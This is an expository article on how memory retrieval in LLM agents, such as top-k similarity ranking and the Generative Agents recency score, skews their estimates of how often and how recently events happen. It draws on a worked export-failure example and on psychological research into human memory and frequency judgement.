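# How memory retrieval in LLM agents distorts their beliefs about how often and how recently things happen

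## How an agent's memory works and what a frequency question asks of it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates a continuation of a text, called the prompt. An LLM agent combines an LLM with software that runs tools, feeds the results back to the model and carries a task through many steps. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *AI Meets Brain*).

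Agents that work for weeks or months therefore need a memory outside the model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions, a personal assistant that keeps up with a user's changing preferences, and a customer-support agent that handles one case over many sessions. In a common design, this memory is a database called the memory store, and each entry is called a record. Before the model answers, a program picks a few records and copies them into the prompt.

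Retrieving a few entries from memory works well when one record holds the answer, as with a user's allergy, but less well for questions about how often something happens or when it last happened. Those answers depend on the whole history, so the rule that selects the entries also shapes the answer. A more capable model has the same problem because it receives only the selected entries.

Giving the model the entire history is sometimes possible but expensive. *DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark with app logs of up to 15 months, reports an average of more than two million tokens (word fragments) per user. Liang and colleagues add that models attend more to the beginning and end of a long prompt than to its middle.

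### From an event to an answer

An imaginary agent exports a company's data ten times a day and has logged 1,000 jobs after 100 days. In the first 90 days, 18 of 900 jobs failed (2%). In the last ten days, 20 of 100 failed (20%). Overall, 38 of the 1,000 jobs failed (3.8%).

Suppose one of these jobs times out on day 97. The agent's software writes a record containing a line of text about the timeout, the date, and perhaps a separate field for the outcome. Formats vary widely. *M-Plan* (2026) describes a planning system whose records hold a task's milestones, the insights from it, the steps the agent took, a flag for success or failure, and a task description that serves as the search key. Other systems attach an importance score, a rating of how much the record matters.

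Next, a separate neural network turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The store keeps the embedding with the text.

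Later a user asks how often the export fails. The system embeds this query with the same network, scores the stored records by their similarity to it, and keeps the k highest. This is top-k retrieval, and the procedure for scoring and choosing records is the retrieval rule. The rule in Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town, scores recency and importance as well as similarity. The software then pastes the chosen records into the prompt along with the question, and the model generates an answer. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the three stages indexing, retrieval and reading.

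The number k is usually small. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) cut histories into chunks of about 512 characters and passed the top eight to the model. In *Rethinking How to Remember*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retrieved at most 25 entries. If the export agent retrieved eight or 25 of its 1,000 records, it would see 0.8% or 2.5% of its history.

Eight records are enough for many questions. But *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) points out that when an answer has to combine more than k sources, top-k retrieval cannot supply everything the answer needs. Finding the youngest candidate in a pile of CVs, for example, requires looking at every CV. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) puts counting in the same class of task. Eight records can show what an export failure looks like, but they are poor evidence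 of how common failures are unless something is known about how they were selected.

### Two questions with different right answers

"How often" sounds like one question, and it is several. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, break such a question into a scope (which part of the history it concerns), a predicate (a test that decides which entries are events of the right kind) and an operation (what to compute from them). For a rate, the operation is a division:

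rate = (entries in scope that pass the test) / (all entries in scope)

"How often has the export failed?" takes in all 1,000 jobs, and the answer is 38/1,000, or 3.8%. This is the historical rate.

Answering "How likely is an export to fail tomorrow?" involves the same test and the same division, but the log does not determine the scope, so somebody has to judge which past jobs resemble tomorrow's. That judgement is fairly easy here. If each job had failed independently with a 2% chance, 20 or more failures in 100 jobs would occur less than once in a trillion tries. Something changed around day 90, so the last 100 jobs are the better guide, and the current rate, estimated from them, is about 20%.

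That figure is less certain than the 3.8%. It assumes that the recent rate will persist, but if an engineer repaired the fault last night, 2% may be more accurate. It is also based on only 100 jobs, so the underlying rate could plausibly be up to about eight percentage points higher or lower. The historical rate has neither problem, because it describes jobs that have already run.

The difference between the two failure rates matters to someone deciding whether to stay late. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of tomorrow's ten exports fails is about 32% at 3.8% per job and about 89% at 20% per job.

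So an estimate is biased only relative to a stated question. An agent that answers "20%" overstates the historical rate by 16.2 points but is about right on the current rate, while one that answers "3.8%" matches the historical rate and understates the current one. Likewise, a retrieval rule that favors recent records distorts an account of the last 100 days but may well improve a forecast. When the user's question could refer to either rate, as "How often does the export fail?" could, the agent should give both and label them.

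### The jobs that did not fail

A rate also needs a denominator. From the 38 failure records, the agent can learn that the export has failed 38 times, but not whether that was out of 50 jobs or 50,000. To calculate the failure rate of 3.8%, it also needs the 962 records of uneventful jobs.

There is least reason for a memory system to store records of successes, or for a search for failures to return them. If the search returns ten failures and nothing else, failures make up 100% of the sample, so the sample is no evidence of how often failures happen.

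Organisations have the same difficulty with incident reports. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study of software releases at the streaming service Prime Video, starts from 377 reports of incidents that followed a code change. According to the study, about 5% of production commits (individual code changes) lead to such an incident. Incident reports alone cannot give that figure, because it also requires a count of all commits, including the harmless ones.

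Even an agent that has every record must specify what the denominator counts. If the 20 recent failures happened at a rate of two a day, then 20% of recent jobs failed, and the export failed on 100% of recent days. Both figures are correct, but an agent that confuses them will be wrong by a factor of five.

Some memory stores make it easier than others to find the denominator of a frequency. Du (2026) notes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that a store of embeddings can find what is most similar to a query, while a structured database can return "all API failures involving service X in the last 7 days" (an API is an interface through which programs call a service). An event ledger, a table with one row per event, is more useful for calculating a frequency if it has a row for every job, because a program can then count successes as well as failures.

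### Four quantities and three gaps

Once the question is clear, it helps to distinguish four numbers. Suppose the user asks for the historical rate of failed exports and the log is complete. The system retrieves ten records, six of which happen to be failures, and the model replies that about half of the exports fail.

| Quantity | What it measures | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | How often the event really happens, as a share of the occasions on which it could | 3.8% |
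| Store rate | Share of stored records that show the event | 3.8% |
| Retrieved rate | Share of retrieved records that show the event | 60% |
| Stated estimate | Frequency that the agent reports or acts on | 50% |

The total error is the stated estimate minus the event rate, and it splits into three parts:

stated estimate − event rate = (store rate − event rate) + (retrieved rate − store rate) + (stated estimate − retrieved rate)

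The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is the storage gap, the second the retrieval gap and the third the reading gap. Here the gaps are 0, +56.2 and −10 points, which total +46.2. The scope has to stay the same throughout, so if the question is about the current rate, the event rate and the store rate must both refer to recent jobs.

The gaps can be positive or negative, so they can offset one another. In the example, the model's reply is closer to the truth than the records it read. A store that misses many failures, combined with a retrieval rule that favours failures, could even produce exactly 3.8%. An agent like this would pass a test that checks only the final answer, but its answer would become wrong if either the store or the retrieval rule changed.

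Drawing records at random would still produce some error. Ten records can show a failure rate of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but never 3.8%, and ten drawn at random from the 1,000 would include no failures about 68% of the time. This error is noise, because the average over many draws would still be 3.8%. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many draws. Similarity ranking tends to produce bias because the same query to the same store normally returns the same records.

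Earlier work has distinguished what an agent's memory stores from what it retrieves. In *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) study agents that negotiate over a mobile network's resources, and call the agents' shared memory "a sampling device". They define retrieval bias independently of the language model that reads the results, and observe that a skewed retrieval rule returns skewed evidence even from a representative store.

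Goyal and Ray made a similar split between storage, retrieval and reading, but they measured lost accuracy rather than rates. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and tested two small open models. To isolate retrieval, they gave the model the exact stored items that contained the answer; to isolate storage, they gave it the original event. When the store held verbatim chunks, the models got 45% of the questions wrong. Retrieval accounted for 36 of those 45 points, reading for eight, and storage for less than one. When the store held summaries written by a model, the error rate was 58%, and 47 of those points came from errors in writing the summaries. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses much the same substitutions but cautions that they point to a likely stage and do not prove a cause.

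Goyal and Ray's method also applies to frequency questions, as does their finding that the weak stage depends on the design of the store. These proportions do not apply, because Goyal and Ray asked about facts, changes and contradictions, where one or a few chunks can hold the answer.

A model can miscount events even when its prompt contains all of them. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B had all 150 steps of an agent's history in its prompt and had to say how often each kind of action occurred. It miscounted five of the eight kinds.

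### Where such beliefs matter

Choosing a tool is the clearest case, since an agent with two ways to export data should prefer the one that fails less often. Some agents judge their tools from memory. The system in *ToolMem* (2025), for example, retrieves 12 entries from each category of its notes on what tools can do. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested how easily a single failure changes such a choice. Models from 11 endpoints saw a log of at least 180 runs for each of two tools, learned that the more reliable one had just failed, and named the tool they would call next. They chose the less reliable tool 0.4% of the time when memory held an irrelevant note, and 11.6% of the time when it held a lesson that the same model had written from the failure.

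The lesson's effect was about 18 points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and about 4 points when it included a statement that they were. That difference fits the distinction between historical and current rates. If failures may come in clusters, a new one could mean that a fault is still present, so switching tools is less clearly a mistake. If failures are independent, one more among hundreds of runs should change almost nothing.

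Risk assessment works the same way. The platform in *SENTRY* (2026) judges a planned change to a company's IT systems partly by retrieving similar past changes, along with any incidents they caused, and condensing them into one risk score. If the search were more likely to return changes that had caused incidents, the score would start too high.

Time is the main difficulty in questions about a user's habits. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attaches a target date to each question, so the right answer may be a current habit or a past one. One question is about a person's financial routines in May 2023, but the history also contains the routines that replaced them in 2025. The best of eight memory methods answered 33.6% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Many errors remained even when the relevant evidence was supplied directly, so retrieval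 does not explain all of them.

A wrong belief about frequency can also stop an agent from gathering the evidence that would correct the belief. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain API call always returns an error. The agent stops making the call, so it never records the successes it would need to estimate the true error rate.

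## Why human memory favours recent and frequent items, and how recall shapes frequency judgements

Like LLM agents, people store far more than they can recall at once, and they judge how common things are from what they recall. Psychologists have studied recall since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments in the 19th century. Their work explains why recent and frequent items come to mind first, and how recall shapes people's judgements of frequency.

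### Memory as a bet on what will be useful

The standard explanation for why memory favours recent and frequent items comes from rational analysis. In this method, a researcher specifies the goal of a mental system and the environment it works in, derives the best possible behaviour, and compares that with what people do. The psychologist John Anderson introduced the term in 1990. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, counts memory among the method's most developed applications, starting with a model that Anderson and Milson published in 1989.

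The goal of memory, on this account, is to find useful items without examining everything. The key quantity is the need probability p, the probability that a person will need a particular memory now. Suppose that considering one memory costs C, in time or effort, and that finding the right one brings a gain G. As Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, set out in 1991, the search takes memories in order of p and stops when

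C > pG

because the next memory is no longer worth its cost. If success is worth 10 units and each look costs 0.5, the search ends once p drops below 5%. Doubling the gain would lower the cut-off to 2.5%, so a more important question justifies a longer search.

Anderson and Schooler claim that memory behaves as if it had made the right statistical inference from how often and how recently a person has used each item. They do not claim that the brain calculates probabilities or examines memories one at a time.

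To test this, they needed to know how past use predicts future need outside the laboratory. They couldn't follow people around and log every demand on their memories, so they used three written records instead. For instance, a reader who sees a word in a *New York Times* headline has to retrieve what it refers to. For each item, they measured how its appearances in the previous 100 days (or, for speech, 100 utterances) related to its chance of appearing in the next one.

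| Record | What counts as a need | Chance of appearing next, if the item appeared in a share F of the last 100 | Exponent for time since last appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* headlines, 1986–87 | A word in a headline | 1.0 × F | 0.73 |
| Speech to children | A word in an utterance | 0.76 × F | 0.77 |
| Anderson's e-mail, 1985–89 | A message from a given sender | 0.9 × F | 0.83 |

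Past frequency predicted almost perfectly how likely an item was to be needed again. The word "Reagan" appeared in headlines on 52 days out of 100, and words with that record had about a 52% chance of appearing the next day. The chance is lower than the past frequency where new words or senders keep turning up.

Recency mattered too. The odds that an item would reappear, p/(1 − p), fell as a power of the time since its last appearance. With an exponent of 0.73, the odds drop by about 40% each time that gap doubles.

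Human forgetting has a similar shape. Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort the earlier learning saved when relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler fitted the savings with

P = 47.56 T^−0.126

where P is the percentage saved and T is the delay in hours. The formula gives about 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Most of the loss comes early, and what survives the first day fades slowly.

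The records also reproduced the spacing effect. People do better with two study sessions close together if the test comes soon after the second, but better with sessions far apart if the test comes much later. Headline words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days followed the same pattern. Anderson and Milson's model attributes this to differences in how quickly items go in and out of use. A burst of appearances followed by a long absence suggests a passing story, while two widely separated appearances suggest a lasting topic.

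The curves match in form but not in exponent, which is 0.126 for Ebbinghaus's data and around 0.8 for the written records. Anderson and Schooler predict only that both curves will be power functions. The link between need and performance can change the exponent, so their theory can fit a wide range of values.

Critics have also called rational analyses "just-so" stories, in which the theorist invents an environment to suit the data. Anderson replies that the headlines and other records are evidence about a real environment, but concedes that the early collections were too small for quantitative predictions. A 2023 study of much larger collections of tweets and Reddit comments found the same broad patterns, but none of the existing mathematical models it tested predicted the details well. A revised version of the 1989 model, which accounts for an item's range (the span of time over which it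 occurs), did better. For example, an item that appears ten times in three days has a much shorter range than one that appears ten times over three months.

### Averages can create a power law

Researchers also dispute whether individual memories fade along a power curve. The main alternative is exponential decay, in which a memory loses the same fraction of its remaining strength in every period, whereas on a power curve that fraction shrinks over time. In a hypothetical example from Anderson and Tweney (1997) (a different Anderson), performance falls by 40% between times 1 and 2 but by only 26% between times 2 and 3.

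But averaging can make exponential curves look like a power curve. Suppose one person forgets half of what remains each day and another forgets 5%. Their average falls from 100% to 72.5% on the first day, a loss of more than a quarter. Between days 10 and 11 it falls from 30.0% to 28.5%, a loss of about a twentieth. Neither person's rate of forgetting has changed, but the fast forgetter has almost nothing left to forget, so the average now falls at close to the slow forgetter's rate.

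*How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) makes the same point mathematically, in general form. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the sense of balance, demonstrates it directly. When the researchers fitted each participant separately, the power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's. When they fitted one curve to all 921 data points, the difference was negligible. The same study cites an analysis of 40 data sets on learning skills, in which an exponential fitted more than 80% of individual learners better than a power function did, even though the power function fitted the averaged data better.

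Other analyses of individual forgetting still favour the power function, and Ebbinghaus's data come from one person. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, a simple power function fits Ebbinghaus's original results better than a sum of two exponentials, but the sum of exponentials fits all three replications better, on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, add that a recall curve also depends on how many memories lie near the threshold for recall, so it may not show how fast any single memory weakens.

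The averaging problem also applies to the headlines, because those curves pool many words. If every word had a fixed daily chance of appearing, high for some and low for others, the time since a word's last appearance would not affect its chance of appearing tomorrow. Recency would still predict need in the pooled data, because the words that appeared yesterday are mostly the common ones.

Both curves fall with time, so both favour recent items, but they differ in how much strength old items keep. If strength is inversely proportional to the square root of age, an item 100 days old keeps 10% of the strength it had at one day, compared with 0.6% if strength falls by 5% a day.

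### Activation mixes how often with how recently

Anderson and Schooler proposed that every use of a memory leaves some strength behind, that this strength decays as a power of its age, and that the strengths from separate uses add up. ACT-R, a widely used computer model of the mind, turns this idea into a score called base-level activation:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each of the n uses, d is the decay rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The usual value of d is 0.5. (Anderson and Schooler's own version has a higher decay rate for uses that follow closely on one another, which is how it reproduces the spacing effect.)

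An item used once, a day ago, has a sum of 1^−0.5 = 1. An item used ten times, all 100 days ago, has a sum of 10 × 100^−0.5 = 10 × 0.1 = 1. Both therefore have an activation of ln 1 = 0. A person whose memory worked this way would find them equally easy to recall, even though one was used ten times and the other only once.

The export jobs from the earlier example show this effect over a longer history. We can treat "the export failed" as a single item that each failure strengthens. The export failed 20 times in the last ten days and 18 times in the 90 days before that, so recent failures make up 53% of the total. But with d = 0.5 and failures spread evenly within each period, the recent failures contribute about 79% of the sum.

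That weighting suits a forecast, but nobody can turn the activation score back into a count, because many different histories produce the same number.

### The most useful memories are not a typical sample

Suppose someone has 200 e-mail contacts, of whom 40 are colleagues. Each colleague has a 5% chance of writing today, and each other contact has a 0.5% chance. An address book that lists the five most likely senders will list five colleagues, which is the best possible list for predicting who will write today.

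The top of the list is a poor basis for estimating anything about the contacts as a whole. Colleagues make up 100% of it, but only 20% of the contacts and about 71% of today's expected messages (the 40 colleagues should send two on average, and the other 160 contacts 0.8). Every probability in the ranking is correct, and the error arises only when somebody treats the top of the list as a sample.

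*Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, which applies rational analysis to another species, compares human memory to an internet search engine. A good search engine puts the most useful pages first, so its first ten results reveal very little about what the web as a whole contains. The central difficulty in inferring frequency from recall is that memory also puts useful items first.

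A ranking can still hold information about frequency. Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2005 that forgetting can help people draw inferences. They used ACT-R to simulate judgements such as which of two cities is larger. Newspapers mention large cities more often, so a person who recognises only one of the two names can do well by choosing it. This rule doesn't help someone who never forgets a city and so recognises both names, or someone who forgets nearly everything and recognises neither. In the simulations, an intermediate amount of forgetting worked best.

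Their argument covers comparisons, such as which city is larger or which of two events is more common. Recognising only one of two cities' names does not show whether that city is twice or 20 times the size of the other. Likewise, an agent could infer from the relative strength of its memories that timeouts are more common than permission errors, but still not know whether the export fails 4% or 40% of the time.

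### From ease of recall to a judgement

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge an event to be more likely when instances of it come to mind more easily. They called this the availability heuristic. It often works because common events tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes recall easy.

In a later experiment, from 1983, they asked some people how many words in a text had "n" as the second-to-last letter, and others how many ended in "ing". People gave a higher estimate for "ing" words, even though these cannot be more numerous, since every "ing" word has an "n" in that position. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to similarity. Words ending in "ing" have a lot in common, so thinking of the category brings many of them to mind, while words with "n" in that position are more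 varied.

*MINERVA-DM* (Dougherty, Gettys and Ogden, 1999) is a mathematical model of likelihood judgements based on a theory of memory in which each experience leaves its own trace. The model compares a question, called the probe, with every trace in memory, then cubes each similarity and adds up the results. A larger total produces a higher judgement of likelihood.

Cubing makes close matches count for much more than loose ones. Ten traces with a similarity of 0.9 contribute 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, while a hundred traces with a similarity of 0.3 contribute 100 × 0.3³ = 2.7. Without cubing, the close matches would contribute 9 and the loose ones 30. So if a person has seen ten failures that closely fit the description in a question and a hundred that only loosely fit another description, the model predicts that the rarer kind will seem more common.

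Dougherty and colleagues report that the model accounts for many known errors, including neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with). Bordalo and colleagues object that it leaves out interference, in which one memory gets in the way of another, and that it can explain some of the best-known errors only with assumptions added for the purpose.

### When one memory gets in the way of another

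In Bordalo and colleagues' model, a person judging a hypothesis H, such as "the export failed", draws experiences from memory. The probability of recalling a particular experience e is

r(e, H) = S(e, H) / (sum of S(u, H) over all experiences u)

where S(e, H) is the average similarity between e and the experiences that belong to H. The top of the fraction is the effect of the cue: asking about failures brings failures to mind. The bottom is interference. Every experience competes for the same recall, so a success that resembles a failure can come up instead.

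The person draws one sample from memory while thinking about failures and another of the same size while thinking about successes. They count only the failures in the first sample and only the successes in the second. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the sum of the two counts.

If failures and successes are the only experiences in play, the chance that a draw prompted by "failure" succeeds is

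r(F) = π_F / (π_F + (S_FS / S_FF) × π_S)

Here π_F and π_S are the true shares of failures and successes, S_FS is the average similarity between a failure and a success, and S_FF is the average similarity among failures. The formula for successes swaps F and S. With large samples, the estimated odds of failure are r(F)/r(S).

Suppose an engineer remembers all 1,000 export jobs, 3.8% of which failed. If a failure and a success are half as similar as two failures or two successes, r(F) is 7.3% and r(S) is 98.1%, which gives an estimated failure rate of about 6.9%. If failures resemble one another more closely, so that S_FS/S_FF falls to 0.2, the estimate rises to about 14.4%. In both cases the engineer's memory contains exactly the right share of failures, so the whole error comes from retrieval.

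The same mechanism can make people overlook rare events they are not asked about. Someone thinking about "causes of death other than floods" will probably recall heart attacks and is unlikely to think of tornadoes, which are unlike most other causes. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain why people save too little for unexpected bills. A broken windscreen, a dentist's fee and a dying tree have little in common, so "unexpected bills" is a poor cue for any of them. Naming the items usually raises the estimate. For example, people give "cancer, heart attack, or other natural causes" a higher probability than "natural causes". In one experiment by other researchers, however, people rated death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" as less likely than death from "any disease", perhaps because the unusual examples drew attention away from common ones.

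Bordalo and colleagues tested the model on students who saw 40 words, one at a time, and then estimated the chance that a word picked at random would name an animal. They then listed the words they remembered.

| Words shown | Alternatives in the question | True share of animals | Mean estimate | Animals as a share of recalled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and people's names | Anything else | 20% | 22.5% | 40% |
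| Animals and people's names | Anything else | 40% | 41.0% | 54% |
| Animals and unrelated words | Anything else | 40% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Animals and people's names | Men's names, women's names | 40% | 38.9% | 50% |

The third row had the same number of animals as the second, but replacing the names with words that had nothing in common raised the estimate by almost 12 percentage points. Splitting "anything else" into men's and women's names lowered it by only about two points. The evidence that rarity itself causes overestimation is weaker here. The error was 2.5 points when animals were 20% of the words and one point when they were 40%, a difference that was only marginally significant.

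When animals made up 20% of the words, they made up 40% of the words students recalled (last column), yet the average estimate was close to the truth. So the students did not just report the share of animals among the words they could list. Part of the gap between 20% and 40% comes from the recall task, which asked for up to 15 animals and then up to 15 other words, and so pushed the share towards half. Students who recalled relatively more animals gave higher estimates, but that correlation does not show that the recalled words caused the higher estimates.

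A second experiment tested whether irrelevant experiences interfere with probability estimates. Students saw 20 orange and 20 blue images, each a word or a number, and estimated the chance that an orange image was a word. Their estimates were lower when more of the blue images were words, apparently because the blue words interfered with recalling the orange ones.

The model makes a fairly precise prediction for this set-up. Let δ be the factor by which similarity shrinks when two images differ in colour or in type. People should overestimate the share of words among the orange images when

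orange words + δ × blue words < orange numbers + δ × blue numbers

In one condition there were 11 orange words, nine orange numbers and 20 blue numbers, so overestimation requires 11 < 9 + 20δ, or δ above 0.1. Students did overestimate. In another condition there were 14 orange words, six orange numbers and 20 blue numbers, so overestimation requires δ above 0.4. Students were about right on average in that condition, so a value of around 0.4 fits both results. When all 20 blue images were words and there were 11 orange words, no value of δ allows overestimation, and students underestimated.

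Both experiments used small, recent and artificial memories, which made it possible to know the true answer. Outside the laboratory, the store of experiences may itself be skewed, which in an agent would be called a storage gap. For example, Bordalo and colleagues mention that people hear about more plane crashes than cases of diabetes because of news coverage.

### Why it can pay to remember disasters

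People also remember extreme events unusually well. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that favouring these events is a good way to make decisions when there is time to consider only a few possibilities.

Their example is Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. A person who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would think of death only one time in six. That person would have to imagine 51 outcomes to be 99.99% sure of considering death at least once. For a one-in-a-million disaster, even a 50% chance of considering it would require imagining almost 700,000 outcomes. No one deliberates for that long, and a person who never thought of the disaster would take the risk.

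Lieder and colleagues therefore propose utility-weighted sampling. Utility is a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the person. Outcome o comes to mind with a probability proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is its probability, u(o) its utility and ū the average utility the person has come to expect. Death in Russian roulette is so much worse than the alternative that it is almost certain to be the first outcome to come to mind.

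That sample greatly exaggerates the chance of death. To correct for this, the model weights each recalled outcome by 1/|u(o) − ū|, so extreme outcomes count for less in the final average. With few samples the correction is incomplete, and the estimate stays biased towards extremes. Lieder and colleagues argue that this bias is worth accepting, because an unbiased estimate from so few samples would vary widely from one occasion to the next.

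To see how much the correction matters, suppose an export failure is ten times as far from the average experience as a routine success. Failures are 38 of the 1,000 jobs, so their total weight in memory is 380 against 962 for successes, and about 28% of recollections will be failures. A person who took that share at face value would estimate a failure rate of 28%. If the person recalled ten jobs and gave each failure a tenth of the weight of a success, the average estimate would be 4.3%, close to the true 3.8%. With only one recollection, weighting makes no difference, because the estimate is either 0% or 100% and averages 28%.

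To test the theory, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. The 78 people who passed attention checks tended to overestimate more extreme events by more (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and suicide by a factor of nine, and underestimated the number of people who had moved home by 52%. However, they did not significantly overestimate major injury or serious illness, which ranked among the five most extreme events.

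Those results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. Murder is rare as well as extreme, and Bordalo and colleagues' model predicts that people overestimate the frequency of rare events named in a question, regardless of how bad those events are. Murders also get a lot of news coverage. An experiment that varied extremity while holding frequency and exposure constant would be a better test than this correlation.

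### What could carry over to a machine

All of these experiments tested people, so applying them to agents means asking which parts of each theory depend on having a human memory.

Human and agent memory differ most clearly in forgetting. A person's memory of an event naturally becomes harder to retrieve over time, while a database record stays the same until a program changes or deletes it. An agent will favour recent records only if its designers build in that preference, for example with a recency weight. Some agent memories directly use ACT-R's activation formula, which by definition combines frequency with recency.

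The economic argument for selecting memories applies only partly to LLM agents. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* notes that an ideal organism with no limits could access every memory without effort. Software comes close to this when it only has to count outcomes, but not when a language model has to read the records. Top-k retrieval also doesn't stop when C > pG. It returns k records even if none of them is worth reading, and it leaves out the next one however useful it would be.

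The human models are most likely to be informative about similarity, because both people and agents use the question itself as a cue. The effect could be stronger in agents, because top-k retrieval gives a record outside the top k no chance of being retrieved, whereas a dissimilar experience in Bordalo and colleagues' model still has some chance of coming to mind. Their students also had to think about both animals and everything else. An agent that sends a single query about failures never searches for successes, so it may lack even the rough balance that a second search would provide. Some easy experiments follow from the model, such as checking whether an agent's estimate changes when a question lists "timeouts, permission errors and full disks" instead of "failures".

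The availability heuristic relies on a feeling of ease during recall, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The model reads the retrieved text and normally receives no signal of how hard the records were to find. The number of records that show the event could still affect its judgement, and it could have picked up human-like habits of judgement in training, but only tests on language models can establish either.

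A database has no emotions, but an importance score can play a similar role by ranking dramatic records higher. Lieder and colleagues' argument may then justify showing an agent a rare disaster before it makes a risky choice, but it does not justify letting the agent use the same records to estimate how often disasters happen, unless the system also tracks how strongly it favoured each record.

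## Ranking by recency: when recent events stand in for the whole history

Many agent memories favor recent records by design. The best-known rule of this kind comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated town of 25 characters, each with its own memory store. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme from *Generative Agents*.

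The rule was meant to help a character recall recent experiences, such as a conversation from that morning, not to measure how often things happen.

### The Generative Agents score

The program gives every record three scores. Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program creates the record, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record's embedding and the query's.

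These numbers have different ranges, so the program rescales each of them to run from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

This is called min-max scaling, and the lowest and highest values are those among the records being scored. The final score is a weighted sum:

score = α_recency × recency + α_importance × importance + α_relevance × relevance

The program then copies the highest-scoring records into the prompt, as many as fit.

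With a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, a record's recency score halves about every 138 hours, or 5.8 days. It falls to 0.027 after 30 days and 0.0007 after 60. The decay restarts whenever the program retrieves the record, which causes separate problems for questions about when something last happened. The calculations below assume that the program has never retrieved any of the records, so recency depends only on the age of the event.

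Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Sheverev and colleagues also describe equal weights, as does a course exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *AURA* (2026) instead uses 0.3 for recency, 0.4 for importance and 0.3 for relevance. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), which adapts the score for coding agents, uses 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance, with a decay of 1% per step.

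Two systems can both use "the Generative Agents score" and still favour recent records to very different degrees, depending on the weights. A new record scores 1 on recency and a 30-day-old record about 0.03. With equal weights, the older record must score 0.97 points higher on importance and relevance combined, out of a possible two, to tie. With the same decay but weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance, it must make up only 0.49 weighted points, which takes a lead of just 0.16 in scaled relevance.

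### Recent compared with what?

Min-max scaling scores a record's recency relative to the other candidates. If the export agent is idle for 60 days, every record's raw recency falls to 0.07% of its earlier value. Scaling cancels this shared factor, so all the records keep their old scores, including the newest, which still scores 1, and the ranking doesn't reflect that the newest evidence is two months old.

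AURA's formula divides importance by ten and uses the raw decay for recency, so idle time does affect the ranking. As idle time grows, all the recency scores fall towards 0, and importance and relevance largely determine the ranking.

The difference in scaled recency between two records also depends on the range of ages among the candidates. In a store that covers 100 days, a record made now and one made 24 hours ago differ by 0.11. If a filter first narrows the candidates to the last 24 hours, those two records become the newest and oldest and differ by 1, as much as the most and least important candidates differ in scaled importance.

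Recency hardly affects how older records rank against each other. The recency scores of a 30-day-old record and a 60-day-old one differ by less than 0.03, so their order depends mainly on importance and relevance.

### Sampling the export log

To isolate the effect of recency, suppose all 1,000 export records are equally important and relevant. (In practice, a question about failures will match some records better than others, which is a separate source of bias.) If the agent retrieves the newest 20, it gets the jobs from the last two days. At the recent failure rate, four of them, or 20%, should be failures.

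When records differ only in age, the decay factor doesn't affect which ones are retrieved. Top-k retrieval depends only on the order of the scores, so a half-life of an hour and a half-life of a year return the same 20 records.

The factor does matter if the program draws records at random, with chances proportional to their recency. The last ten days contain 10% of the jobs but 70% of the total weight, because 1 − 0.995^240 is about 0.70. The expected failure rate in the sample is therefore

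0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 2% = 14.6%

For a question about the whole history, the retrieval gap is +16.2 points with the newest 20 records and +10.8 points with the weighted draw. For a question about tomorrow, the newest 20 records give the right rate on average, while the weighted draw's 14.6% is 5.4 points too low because it blends an old rate with a new one.

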